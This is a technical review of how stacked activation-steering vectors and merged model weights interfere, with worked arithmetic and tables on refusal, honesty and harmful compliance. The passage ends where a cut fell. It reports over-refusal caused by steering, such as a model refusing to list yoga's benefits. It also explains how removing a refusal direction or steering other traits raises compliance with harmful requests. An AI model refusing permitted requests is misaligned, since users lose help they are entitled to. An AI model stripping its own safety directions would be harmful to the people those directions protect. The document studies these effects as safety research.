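# Predicting interference when several safety steering interventions are applied at once

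## What stacked steering is and how interference is defined

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. An engineer finds a direction in the model's internal state that is associated with a behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, and adds a multiple of that direction to the state whenever the model processes text. The direction is called a steering vector, and the multiplier is called its strength.

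Researchers have made steering vectors for honesty, refusal, warmth, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and many other traits, but they mostly derive and test each one alone. A deployed assistant needs several of these traits together, so the obvious approach is to apply several vectors at once. A stack is two or more steering interventions active in the same run of the model. Stacks often work poorly. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) found that simply adding vectors was "largely unsuccessful" as the number of behaviours grew. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and proposes another way to combine vectors.

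### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers, usually several thousand long. The list at a given layer is the token's activation. Modern language models are mostly transformers, which pass these lists through a long sequence of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, has 80. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write out what one layer does to an activation h:

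h̃ = h + Attention(h of this token and of all earlier tokens)

next h = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP is a small network that works on one token at a time. Both steps add their output to the existing activation, so the activation is a running sum, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into probabilities for the next token.

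A vector added at layer 14 stays in the sum, so it is part of every later layer's input. If an engineer adds two vectors a and b at the same layer, with strengths α and β, the later layers receive only the total, h + αa + βb. In effect, the engineer has added one new vector, αa + βb, that nobody has tested. The addition is exact, but the later layers are not linear, so their response to the total can be larger or smaller than the sum of their responses to a and b separately.

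### Difference of means

The commonest way to make a steering vector is difference of means. It needs two contrasting sets of examples, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. The engineer runs the model on both, records the activations at one layer and one token position, averages each set and subtracts:

v = (mean of h over positive examples) − (mean of h over negative examples)

The subtraction removes what the two sets of examples share and keeps every difference between them, including unwanted ones, so the examples need to be matched carefully. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice prompts that are identical up to the letter of the answer.

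Even for a well-studied behaviour such as refusal, vectors made for the same model from different examples can be quite different. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) made seven refusal vectors for the model Tülu-3-8B, each from 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers but from a different dataset. They then measured how often each vector could flip the model's response, from refusing to complying on harmful requests and from complying to refusing on harmless ones. The best vector scored 0.99 out of 1 and the worst 0.73.

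Strengths do not carry over between set-ups either. If v keeps its original length, a strength of 1 moves an activation by the full gap between the two averages. If the engineer first scales v to length 1, the strength is the distance moved. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) needed a strength of 100 on Gemma-2-9b and 2.5 on Llama 3 8B.

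A task vector is the same kind of subtraction done on a model's weights, the numbers set by training. It is the weights after fine-tuning on a task minus the weights before. Merging combines several fine-tuned models into one by adding or averaging their task vectors. These vectors can also conflict, so research on merging, including methods for resolving conflicts, provides evidence about stacked steering.

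### Adding, removing and setting

An engineer can do more with a direction than add it. Let u be the vector v scaled to length 1. The product h·u is the activation's component along u, which indicates how strongly the behaviour is present. The table uses invented numbers to show what three operations do to two tokens whose components start at 2 and 5. The vector αv has length 3, and the chosen value s is 4.

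| Operation | Formula | 2 becomes | 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a vector | h′ = h + αv | 5 | 8 |
| Remove a component | h′ = h − (h·u)u | 0 | 0 |
| Set a component to s | h′ = h − (h·u)u + su | 4 | 4 |

Adding preserves the difference between the tokens, so the outcome still depends on the prompt. Removing and setting erase it. Removal looks like the neutral choice, but Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that a component of zero need not mean that the behaviour is absent, because typical activations often lie far from zero. When they removed the refusal component from a model called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, it produced gibberish. Their remedy is to choose s from data:

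s = (mean of h·u over negative examples) + α × (length of v)

A strength of 0 now sets the component to the average value it has when the behaviour is absent, and a strength of 1 sets it to the average value it has when the behaviour is present. With this correction, the same model wrote coherent text.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order of stacked interventions matters when they set the activation's components along particular directions, though it doesn't matter when both add fixed vectors at the same layer. If the first intervention sets the component along one direction and the second then moves the activation a distance d along another, the second changes the first component by d times the cosine similarity of the two directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for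 vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point opposite ways. The paper's vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AIs have a cosine similarity of 0.87, so moving the activation along one also moves it 87% as far along the other.

### Honesty, harmlessness and refusal

An honesty vector comes from examples that differ in whether the model reports what it believes. For *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios about a model's mistakes. In each one, the model is told in its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the user's message) that it has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and an affected user asks about it. Each scenario has two versions, identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully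 or to deflect. The researchers fitted a classifier to distinguish the two sets of activations, and the direction it found is close to the difference of their means.

Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, also start from honest and dishonest pairs, but use the main axis of variation among the differences instead of their average. They distinguish honesty from accuracy. They use the MASK benchmark, which elicits a model's belief under neutral conditions, then applies pressure to say something false, and compares the two answers, so a model that sincerely repeats a mistaken belief passes.

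To find a direction for refusal, Arditi and colleagues compared 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones. They computed the difference in mean activations at every layer and at each token position after the user's instruction. They then used separate validation data to choose the candidate that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. They found such a direction in 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

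A vector built with this recipe could represent either harmfulness or refusal, because the harmful instructions are dangerous and the model also usually declines them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by adding harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. Activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the user's instruction, regardless of whether the model went on to refuse, and by whether the model refused at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting that closes the user's turn.

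Grouping alone cannot show that harmfulness and refusal are distinct, because a model that wrongly refuses may have misjudged the request. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they followed harmless requests with a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same steering makes the model refuse ordinary harmless requests. This is fairly strong evidence that the two directions are distinct, since the model can be made to refuse a request without changing its assessment of whether the request is harmful.

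A harmlessness vector comes from the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the instruction. Subtracting harmless from harmful gives a vector that makes the model treat requests as more dangerous, which is what a safety team normally wants. The reverse subtraction sounds more like "harmlessness" but should have the opposite effect. If a stack includes both a harmlessness vector and a refusal vector, both affect whether the model refuses, though in different ways, and either can cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

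It is less clear how many refusal directions exist. Joad and colleagues built 11 from different kinds of request, including ones that are merely incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, and found that the typical cosine similarity between directions was only 0.4 to 0.6. A forum summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes refusal directions as fairly consistent across risk categories and harmfulness directions as more variable. These findings are fairly easy to reconcile, because Joad and colleagues also found that the directions for safety-related refusals are closer to one another than to the rest.

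### Spillover, interaction and interference

Defining interference takes four measurements of one outcome. Call them Y0 with no steering, YA with intervention A alone, YB with intervention B alone, and YAB with both. If A is the intervention meant to control this outcome, then:

spillover of B = YB − Y0

interaction = YAB − YA − YB + Y0

Spillover is what B does, on its own, to an outcome that belongs to A. Interaction is what remains of the stack's effect after the separate effects of A and B have been added up. Together they account exactly for what adding B does to A's result:

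YAB − YA = spillover + interaction

Interference is any loss of A's intended effect caused by adding B, through either route or both.

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests unsteered, 92% with a refusal vector, 74% with an honesty vector and 82% with both. The refusal vector alone adds 12 points, and the honesty vector's spillover is 74 − 80 = −6 points. If the effects added up, the model would refuse 80 + 12 − 6 = 86% with both vectors. It refuses 82%, so the interaction is −4 points. Adding the honesty vector to the refusal vector therefore lowers refusal by 10 points, 6 from spillover and 4 from interaction. A team that compared the stack only with the unsteered model would see refusal rise from 80% to 82% and might well be satisfied, even though most of the refusal vector's 12-point gain has been lost.

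The split matters because spillover can be measured before anyone builds a stack, whereas interaction can be measured only by running the vectors together. Spillover can also be large. When Li and colleagues steered Qwen 14B towards "self-awareness", a trait with no obvious connection to safety, its harmful compliance rate (the share of harmful requests it answers) rose from 4% to 42%. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, report an average rise from 24.5% to 35.0% on a smaller Qwen model, across three steered traits and a range of attacks.

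Ogasawara and colleagues give all four measurements for a real pair. They wanted a model suited to therapy, warm but not sycophantic, so they steered towards warmth and away from sycophancy. With ordinary addition the scores, in percent, were:

| Outcome | Neither | Anti-sycophancy alone | Warmth alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (higher is better) | 61.5 | 26.5 | 66.0 | 30.0 |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 85.0 | 46.0 | 84.5 | 51.5 |

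Under the definitions above, the loss in the warmth row is almost all spillover, and the loss in the sycophancy row is due to interaction. The warmth vector's result drops by 36 points in the stack, from 66.0 to 30.0. Spillover from the anti-sycophancy vector explains 35 of those points, and the remaining 1 could easily be noise. In the sycophancy row, the anti-sycophancy vector's result worsens by 5.5 points, from 46.0 to 51.5. The warmth vector alone had lowered sycophancy by half a point, so the interaction is +6 points, which a test of the warmth vector by itself would have missed.

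Ogasawara and colleagues note that sycophancy was already near saturation in the unsteered model, which left the warmth vector little room to raise it. This may explain the miss, since the warmth vector could have a visible effect once the other vector had lowered sycophancy. Interaction of this kind depends partly on the measurement scale. In the invented example, adding effects in percentage points predicts 86% refusal for the stack. Adding them in log-odds, a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, predicts about 89%, which increases the shortfall from 4 points to 7. Neither scale is the correct one, so an interaction figure means little unless the scale is reported with it.

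### Four ways a stack fails

Cancellation happens when two vectors point partly in opposite directions. Ghasemi and colleagues studied conversational tones in Llama-3.2-3B and found that the vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine similarity of −0.45 at layer 14. If two such vectors have the same length, adding them reduces the push along each one's direction to 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 of what it would be alone. Much of this effect should already appear as spillover when either vector is applied alone, because it pushes against the other's direction.

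Dominance occurs when steering vectors have unequal lengths. At layer 7 of the same model, the longest personality vector was 2.8 times the length of the shortest. If two vectors with this length ratio are at right angles and are added with equal strengths, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the longer and 0.34 with the shorter, so the model is steered almost entirely towards one trait. The ratio fell to 1.4 at layer 14, and the dominant trait changed with depth, so strengths that balance the traits at one layer may not balance them at another.

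Vectors that point in similar directions can also cause problems. "Casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine similarity of 0.46, which makes the combined push along each direction 1.46 times the intended one, an effect called overshoot. With refusal vectors, overshoot leads to over-refusal. Joad and colleagues found that raising the strength along any of their 11 directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. One model, steered with the refusal vector of Arditi and colleagues, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Too much steering can even reduce the behaviour it is meant to increase. In tests by Ogasawara and colleagues, the effect of the power-seeking vector peaked at a strength of about 0.5 and declined beyond that. Two overlapping vectors that are each below the peak alone can exceed it when combined, and the lost effect then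 appears as interaction.

The last failure is loss of coherence, when the output stops being fluent, relevant text. *Creative Collision*, a 2026 study that blends vectors for two film directors' personas, links this loss to the length of the combined vector. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.29, so mixing them half and half gives a vector 0.80 times as long as either alone, and the text became more fluent. Adding them at full strength, as a stack normally does, would give a vector 1.61 times as long as either alone. Herbster and colleagues saw coherence degrade severely when they added a compassion vector at high strength beyond layer 30 of Llama-3.3-70B. A garbled reply to a harmful request can be counted as safe because it doesn't comply with the request. Li and colleagues guard against this by having their automated judge sort replies into safe, jailbroken and non-comprehensible.

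## How merged model weights conflict, and how the conflicts are resolved

A merge does to a model's weights what a stack does to its activations: it adds together several changes that somebody made and tested separately. The simplest method, Task Arithmetic, has the same form as adding steering vectors:

merged weights = W + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

W is the starting model that all the fine-tuned models share, each τ is a task vector, and λ is a strength. With λ = 1/n, the formula gives the plain average of the n models. A task vector has one entry, called an update, for every parameter (individual weight) in the model, so researchers can study conflicts one parameter at a time.

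### Three sources of conflict

In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) name three sources of conflict. The most damaging is a difference of sign, where training on one task raised a parameter and training on another lowered it. The two updates partly cancel, leaving the parameter at a value that may suit neither task.

Updates can also agree in sign but differ greatly in size, usually because the models had different learning rates, amounts of data or training times. The model with the larger updates then dominates the merge, just as the longest steering vector dominates a stack of them.

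The remaining source of conflict is redundancy. Fine-tuning slightly changes many parameters, including ones that have little to do with the task. These small updates are harmless in the model they came from, but in a merge they add noise and dilute the updates that matter. If a parameter is important to one model and irrelevant to ten others, averaging all eleven leaves about an eleventh of the important update.

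In *TIES-MERGING*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a task vector is redundant. When they kept only the largest 20% of the updates in each of eleven fine-tuned models and reset the rest to zero, average performance hardly changed. They then flipped the signs of randomly chosen updates. Performance fell steadily as they flipped more of the largest 20% or 30%, but flipping the smaller updates had little effect. Sign conflicts therefore matter mainly where both updates are large.

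Sign conflicts between task vectors are common. Yadav and colleagues found them among the largest 20% of updates even when they merged only two models, and the share of parameters affected grew with each model added. They also found about as much conflict among ten models trained on the same task as among models trained on different tasks. Their explanation is that a large network has many more parameters than a task requires, so separate training runs can reach the same performance by moving the same parameters in different directions. A sign conflict is therefore poor evidence that two tasks are opposed.

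### TIES-Merging, step by step

TIES-Merging, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with redundancy and sign conflict in three steps. It trims each task vector by keeping the largest updates, typically the top 20%, and setting the others to zero. For each parameter, it elects a sign by adding up the remaining updates and taking the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the updates that have the elected sign and multiplies the result by a strength λ.

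Take one parameter that three tasks want to change by +0.8, +0.1 and −0.6, with λ set to 1.

| Stage | Task A | Task B | Task C | Merged update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| TIES, after trimming | +0.8 | 0 | −0.6 | |
| TIES, after electing the positive sign | +0.8 | left out | left out | +0.8 |

TIES trims the +0.1 because it falls below the cutoff for task B's vector. The surviving updates add up to +0.2, so TIES chooses the positive sign and the merged update is +0.8. But if most of task B's updates were smaller than 0.1, its +0.1 would survive, and the merged update would be the average of 0.8 and 0.1, which is 0.45.

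Plain averaging leaves tasks A and C each 0.7 away from their target values. TIES gives task A exactly its target value and discards task C's, which leaves task C 1.4 away. Because TIES selects which value to keep by size, nothing in the method would protect task C if it were the refusal of dangerous requests.

Song and Zheng describe the sign election as majority voting, but the formula adds up magnitudes, so one large update can outweigh several small ones. For example, updates of +0.8, −0.3 and −0.3 sum to +0.2, so the positive sign wins even though two of the three updates are negative. The problem of unequal magnitudes therefore remains, because a model with larger updates has more influence on every election.

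TIES improved on earlier merging methods in 2023. Yadav and colleagues merged seven versions of T5-large, an older language model, each fine-tuned on a different task. The separate models averaged 88.8% on their own tasks, and one model trained on all seven tasks together scored 88.1%. Among the merged models, plain averaging of the weights scored 59.6%, Task Arithmetic 73.3% and TIES 76.9%. TIES therefore recovered only about 60% of what plain averaging had lost.

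A further experiment shows that a merged model's performance depends heavily on choosing the right signs. The researchers merged eleven models fine-tuned by learning vectors that rescale activations, a method closer to steering than ordinary fine-tuning is. TIES, which elects the signs, scored 66.4%, while the separate models scored 71.4%. When the researchers instead took the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks, the merged model scored 72.0%, but this required the joint training that merging is supposed to avoid. Estimating the signs from 32 examples per task required less training, but the merged model scored 67.7% at best.

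Yadav and colleagues also removed the parts of TIES one at a time. On validation data for the same eleven tasks, the full method scored 70.7%. It scored 69.6% without the sign election and 67.5% with the trimmed zeros counted in the average. Fixing the strength at 1 instead of tuning it lowered the score most, to 65.5%. In this test, leaving the trimmed zeros out of the average and tuning the strength mattered more than resolving sign conflicts.

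### Random dropping and singular value decomposition

DARE ("drop and rescale") sets each update to zero with probability p and divides the remaining updates by 1 − p, which keeps each update's expected value the same. With p = 0.9, an update of +0.8 becomes 0 with probability 0.9 and +8 with probability 0.1.

Dropping makes collisions rare. At p = 0.9, the chance that task A's +0.8 and task C's −0.6 both survive at the same parameter is 1%. But the expected total is the same as before, so DARE does not resolve the conflict in favor of either task. It spreads the tasks over different parameters and relies on each task's updates being redundant enough that a random tenth of them is sufficient.

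DELLA refines this by making larger updates more likely to be kept. Engineers can follow either method with a TIES-style election, and the combinations are called DARE-TIES and DELLA-TIES.

All these methods treat a model's parameters as a long list of unrelated numbers. In fact, most parameters belong to matrices, each of which turns one list of activations into another, and deleting scattered entries can break up the patterns in a matrix. Singular value decomposition keeps the patterns whole. It rewrites a layer's update as a sum of simple pieces:

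update = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each piece, v is a pattern the layer detects in its input, u is the direction it adds to its output in response, and s is the strength of that response. A few pieces with large s often account for most of the update.

A method called TSVM keeps the strongest pieces from every task. It then replaces the u directions from all the tasks with the nearest set of mutually perpendicular directions, does the same for the v patterns, and adds the pieces up. Tasks that wrote to overlapping directions now write to separate ones, but each direction has moved somewhat from where training put it.

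### Merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Most tests of these methods use tasks such as answering questions or classifying images. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested them on objectives much closer to those of a safety stack. The researchers started from two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and trained five versions of each. Three versions were each trained on data for a single objective (helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness). A fourth was trained on data for helpfulness and honesty, and a fifth on data for helpfulness and harmlessness. The training used direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one in each pair more likely.

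The researchers used twelve existing methods and a new one, RESM, to merge the five versions. RESM builds on TSVM by giving more weight to models with unusually large updates in a layer and by varying the number of pieces it keeps in each layer. For comparison, the researchers trained single models on a mixture of all the data, choosing the mixture in three ways. The best of the three, Hummer, filters out data whose objectives conflict.

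Eight tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and conversation measured helpfulness. The honesty score is the share of replies to 500 prompts that contained no hallucination, so it is closer to a measure of accuracy than of whether the model reports what it believes. The harmlessness score averages the share of replies to harmful requests that were safe and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. The table shows these two shares separately. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

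| Version | Llama: honesty | Llama: safe replies | Llama: harmless requests answered | Mistral: honesty | Mistral: safe replies | Mistral: harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Honesty training alone | 54.7 | 92.2 | 22.0 | 65.2 | 84.0 | 60.8 |
| Harmlessness training alone | 53.3 | 92.4 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 85.4 | 69.5 |
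| Best data mixture (Hummer) | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
| Task Arithmetic | 57.3 | 91.4 | 28.3 | 61.0 | 83.9 | 71.0 |
| TIES | 54.3 | 89.1 | 29.1 | 58.7 | 82.2 | 81.1 |
| TSVM | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 61.1 | 83.3 | 78.5 |
| RESM | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other. On Mistral, honesty training made replies to harmful requests about 6 points safer, but it also cut the share of harmless requests answered by about 14 points, so its side effect was over-refusal. Harmlessness training lowered Mistral's honesty score by about 3 points and Llama's by only 0.2, or about one prompt in 500.

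The researchers rank the methods by average percentage gain over the starting model across the three objectives. RESM ranks first, with gains of 15.0% on Llama and 3.4% on Mistral, compared with 10.2% and 1.5% for the best data mixture. TSVM also beats that mixture on both models, but most of the merges do not.

On Llama, mixing the data was the better choice if the priority is to keep harmful compliance low, despite RESM's ranking. RESM's gain came mostly from its harmlessness score, which rose only because the model answered more harmless requests. The share of safe replies fell from 91.2% to 89.9% with RESM, while the data mixture raised it to 92.1%. On Mistral, RESM improved both parts of the harmlessness score and beat the mixture on both.

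All thirteen Mistral merges scored below the starting model on honesty, even though training for honesty alone had raised the score by 3 points. Differences of a point or two on 500 prompts could be chance, but the direction is consistent. Much of the loss was probably foreseeable, because the version trained for helpfulness and harmlessness scored only 50.6% on honesty before merging, nearly 12 points below the starting model. Testing each model on every objective before the merge would have revealed this side effect.

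Helpfulness scores changed little, staying between 58% and 60% for most Llama merges and between 42% and 43% for most Mistral ones. On Llama, RESM scored 59.6% and the data mixture 60.4%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the task vectors may conflict because each contains its own version of helpfulness, one favouring coding, for example, and another favouring common-sense questions. This could happen because people and models that compare answers tend to prefer the more helpful one, whatever quality the dataset is supposed to teach. The researchers did not measure this effect, but their explanation is plausible. The same could happen with steering vectors, since a difference of means keeps every difference between its two sets of examples.

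Merging separately trained models with RESM also improved the combined measure more than training on the objectives one after another. In a second experiment, the researchers trained each model on helpfulness and honesty, then on helpfulness and harmlessness, then on helpfulness alone. Llama gained 12.2% and Mistral 0.4% from this sequential training, compared with 14.6% and 2.8% from RESM. Mistral's honesty score fell below its starting value with both methods, to 57.4% with sequential training and 59.2% with RESM.

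### LED-Merging and the price of safety

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, studied a different conflict, between safety and specialist skills. They merged safety-trained chat models with models fine-tuned for mathematics or coding, which often comply with more harmful requests. LED-Merging has three steps, called location, election and disjoint merging:

1. Location scores each parameter's importance to a task by multiplying its value by the gradient of the model's error, which estimates how much the error would change if the parameter were zero.
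2. Election keeps the parameters that rank highly in both the starting model and the fine-tuned one.
3. Disjoint merging discards the updates to any parameter that more than one task has claimed.

In the example with +0.8 and −0.6, if the parameter is selected for both task A and task C, it keeps its starting value and neither task's update is applied. This avoids favoring either task at that parameter, but one task can still perform better overall if it depends less on the parameters selected for both.

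That is roughly what happened when Ma and colleagues merged two versions of Mistral-7B. They measured the rate of compliance with harmful requests from HarmBench and accuracy on school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

| Mistral-7B version | Harmful compliance (lower is better) | GSM8K accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 54.75% | 50.19% |
| Mathematics model | 46.00% | 75.36% |
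| Task Arithmetic | 55.75% | 60.88% |
| TIES | 62.00% | 59.21% |
| LED-Merging without the disjoint step | 63.00% | 72.93% |
| LED-Merging | 16.00% | 50.34% |

The disjoint step mostly changes which objective the merged model meets, from mathematical skill to safety. Without the step, the merged model keeps nearly all of the mathematics model's skill but complies with 63% of harmful requests. With the step, harmful compliance falls to 16%, but accuracy on GSM8K is no better than the chat model's. On MATH, a harder test, the model merged with the disjoint step keeps about a quarter of the mathematics model's advantage over the chat model.

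The 16% also needs explaining, because it is far below either parent's rate. Ma and colleagues credit how they selected safety-related parameters. Another possibility is that the merge damaged the model's ability to carry out requests in general, including harmful ones. Other merging methods caused extreme cases of this damage, leaving some models so incoherent that Ma and colleagues did not report safety scores for them.

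Results on Llama-3-8B are similar. A merge of chat, mathematics and coding models had a harmful compliance rate of 20.75% with LED-Merging, 32.00% with Task Arithmetic and 41.25% with TIES. The chat model alone had a rate of 21.50%, so LED-Merging preserved its safety. However, the LED-Merging model scored 52.39% on GSM8K, while the chat and mathematics models had each scored about 80%. According to the paper's abstract, which cites this same score, the method preserves 95% of utility, but the score is only 66% of the mathematics model's. The coding results were better. A merge of just the chat and coding models solved 47.2% of the problems in one coding test, against 33.6% for the coding model alone, and complied with 14.75% of harmful requests.

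### Where these methods stand now

TIES and DARE are still standard references, and in their 2026 survey Song and Zheng treat them as the foundation for many newer methods. Some of these select which updates to keep based on all the task vectors together, and others set a separate strength for each layer. But recent large comparisons give little reason to prefer elaborate conflict resolution to simple addition or averaging.

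Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested six merging methods on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they collected twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions, merged random subsets of them and ran sixteen benchmarks. Only Task Arithmetic reliably beat the starting model and the individual versions, usually by less than 1%. TIES stayed close to the starting model, and three methods based on singular value decomposition usually brought no notable improvement.

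The comparison puts TIES at a disadvantage. Hitit and colleagues ran TIES at a strength of 0.1, against 1 for Task Arithmetic, and a low strength alone keeps a merge close to its starting point. They also tested whether merging makes a generally better model, whereas the 2023 tests measured whether a merge keeps its members' separate skills. The 2023 question is closer to that of a safety stack, but the stack's members overlap and conflict as the publicly available models do.

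In *Souper-Model*, Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025) merged three 8-billion-parameter models that specialise in calling software tools, and some of the merges failed outright. The original models scored 33% to 34% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while the TIES and DARE merges scored about 8%. Even accuracy at calling tools fell, from 68–72% to about 44%. Scores on TQA, a question-answering test, rose slightly, so a team that checked only that test would have thought the merge had succeeded.

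Maiti and colleagues average models without trying to resolve conflicts between parameters. Their method finds groups of test questions where a model's score on one group only weakly predicts its score on another, picks the best model for each group and searches for the best weighted average of those models. This produced scores of 38.9% on MMLU-Pro and 76.5% on tool calling, higher than any of the parent models on both. On tool calling, a plain average of all five candidate models scored 69.8%. Choosing which models to include raised this to 74.0%, and tuning the averaging weights raised it to 76.5%. The tool-calling figures are somewhat inflated because Maiti and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose the models and weights, but the MMLU-Pro score does not have this problem.

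Song and Zheng say it is an open question when interference is irreconcilable, meaning no method of combining the models could remove it. They also see a need for ways to estimate from the task vectors, before merging, how well the merged model will work.

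## What predicts whether a weight merge succeeds

To predict whether a merge will succeed, researchers need a definition of success and a measurable property of the separate models that correlates with it. They have had a workable definition since 2023. The evidence is mixed on whether the obvious property, the angle between two task vectors, predicts success.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call the ideal outcome weight disentanglement. They assume that each task has its own inputs and that no input belongs to two tasks. Let f(x; W) be the output of a model with weights W on input x, and let α be the strength of each task vector τ. The merged model is disentangled if:

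f(x; W + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x; W + αₜτₜ) when x is an input of task t

f(x; W + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x; W) when x belongs to none of the tasks

On photographs of cars, the merged model behaves as if only the car vector had been added, and on anything unrelated to its tasks, it behaves like the starting model. If this holds at every strength, including zero, both spillover and interaction are zero. A merged model can meet this condition and still classify cars poorly, if the car vector alone produced an equally poor classifier.

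The disentanglement error measures how far a pair of task vectors departs from this ideal:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = (share of task 1's inputs where adding α₂τ₂ changes the answer of W + α₁τ₁) + (share of task 2's inputs where adding α₁τ₁ changes the answer of W + α₂τ₂)

Suppose merging changes the car model's answer on 8% of car photographs and the digit model's answer on 5% of digits. The error is then 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 2. It counts every change, including corrections of earlier mistakes, so it is stricter than a measure of lost accuracy.

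Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues mapped this error for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to written labels. The error was small near the starting weights and grew once both strengths exceeded 1, which helps explain why Task Arithmetic usually works best at strengths below 1.

Disentanglement also depends on pre-training. Fine-tuning CLIP's architecture from random weights produced separate models that averaged 48.5% on eight tasks, but the merged model scored 5.5%, about the same as an untrained one.

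### What a linear model fixes

One explanation for why task vectors can be added at all is that fine-tuning moves the weights very little. Over a small enough distance, a model's output is nearly linear in its weights:

f(x; W + τ) ≈ f(x; W) + τ·J(x)

J(x) is the gradient of the output on x, which lists how much that output would change for a small change in each weight. If the formula were exact, adding two task vectors would change the output by τ₁·J(x) + τ₂·J(x). The vectors would not interact in the model's raw outputs, but spillover could still occur because τ₂·J(x) can be large on task 1's inputs.

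Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this explanation by applying ordinary task vectors to a linear version of CLIP. On ViT-B/32, accuracy after merging eight tasks fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, so ordinary fine-tuning had relied on the non-linear part of the model. But the linear merge kept 81.9% of its separate models' accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the ordinary merge. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the linear version directly, which recovered most of the lost accuracy on single tasks.

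| CLIP version | Ordinary: merged accuracy | Ordinary: share kept | Linear: merged accuracy | Linear: share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 71.4% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.5% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 86.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 85.1% | 88.8% | 88.5% | 93.5% |

The share kept is the merged model's accuracy on each task divided by the accuracy of the model fine-tuned only on that task, averaged over the eight tasks.

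Subtracting a task vector also removed the unwanted skill more completely after linear fine-tuning. On ViT-B/32, accuracy on the unwanted task fell to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Both methods preserved at least 95% of the accuracy on a control task.

The linear merges still lost 6.5% to 15% of the accuracy of the separate models. A linear model has no interaction in its raw outputs, so the remaining loss must come from spillover, at least before the outputs are turned into labels. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was also smaller on the largest model, at 3.4 points.

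### Training task vectors towards right angles

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, make the case for orthogonality. Using the same linear approximation, they show that task j leaves task t undisturbed when:

τⱼ·J(x) = 0 for every input x of task t

The condition requires a right angle between one task's vector and the model's gradient on the other task's data. Checking it during training would require that data, which the people training a model for merging often don't have. OrthoReg, the method Liu and colleagues propose, instead adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

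loss = task loss + penalty weight × (sum over layers of ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²)

ΔW is the update to one layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix, and the double bars stand for the sum of the squares of all the entries. The penalty is zero when the update's columns are at right angles and each has length 1.

Nothing in this formula refers to another task. The argument that it nevertheless reduces interference between tasks has three steps:

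1. A task vector is built up from gradients on its own task's data, so J(x) on a typical input of task t points roughly along τₜ. The angle between τⱼ and τₜ can then stand in for the angle between τⱼ and J(x).
2. The penalty limits the length of τⱼ, and with it the size of any disturbance.
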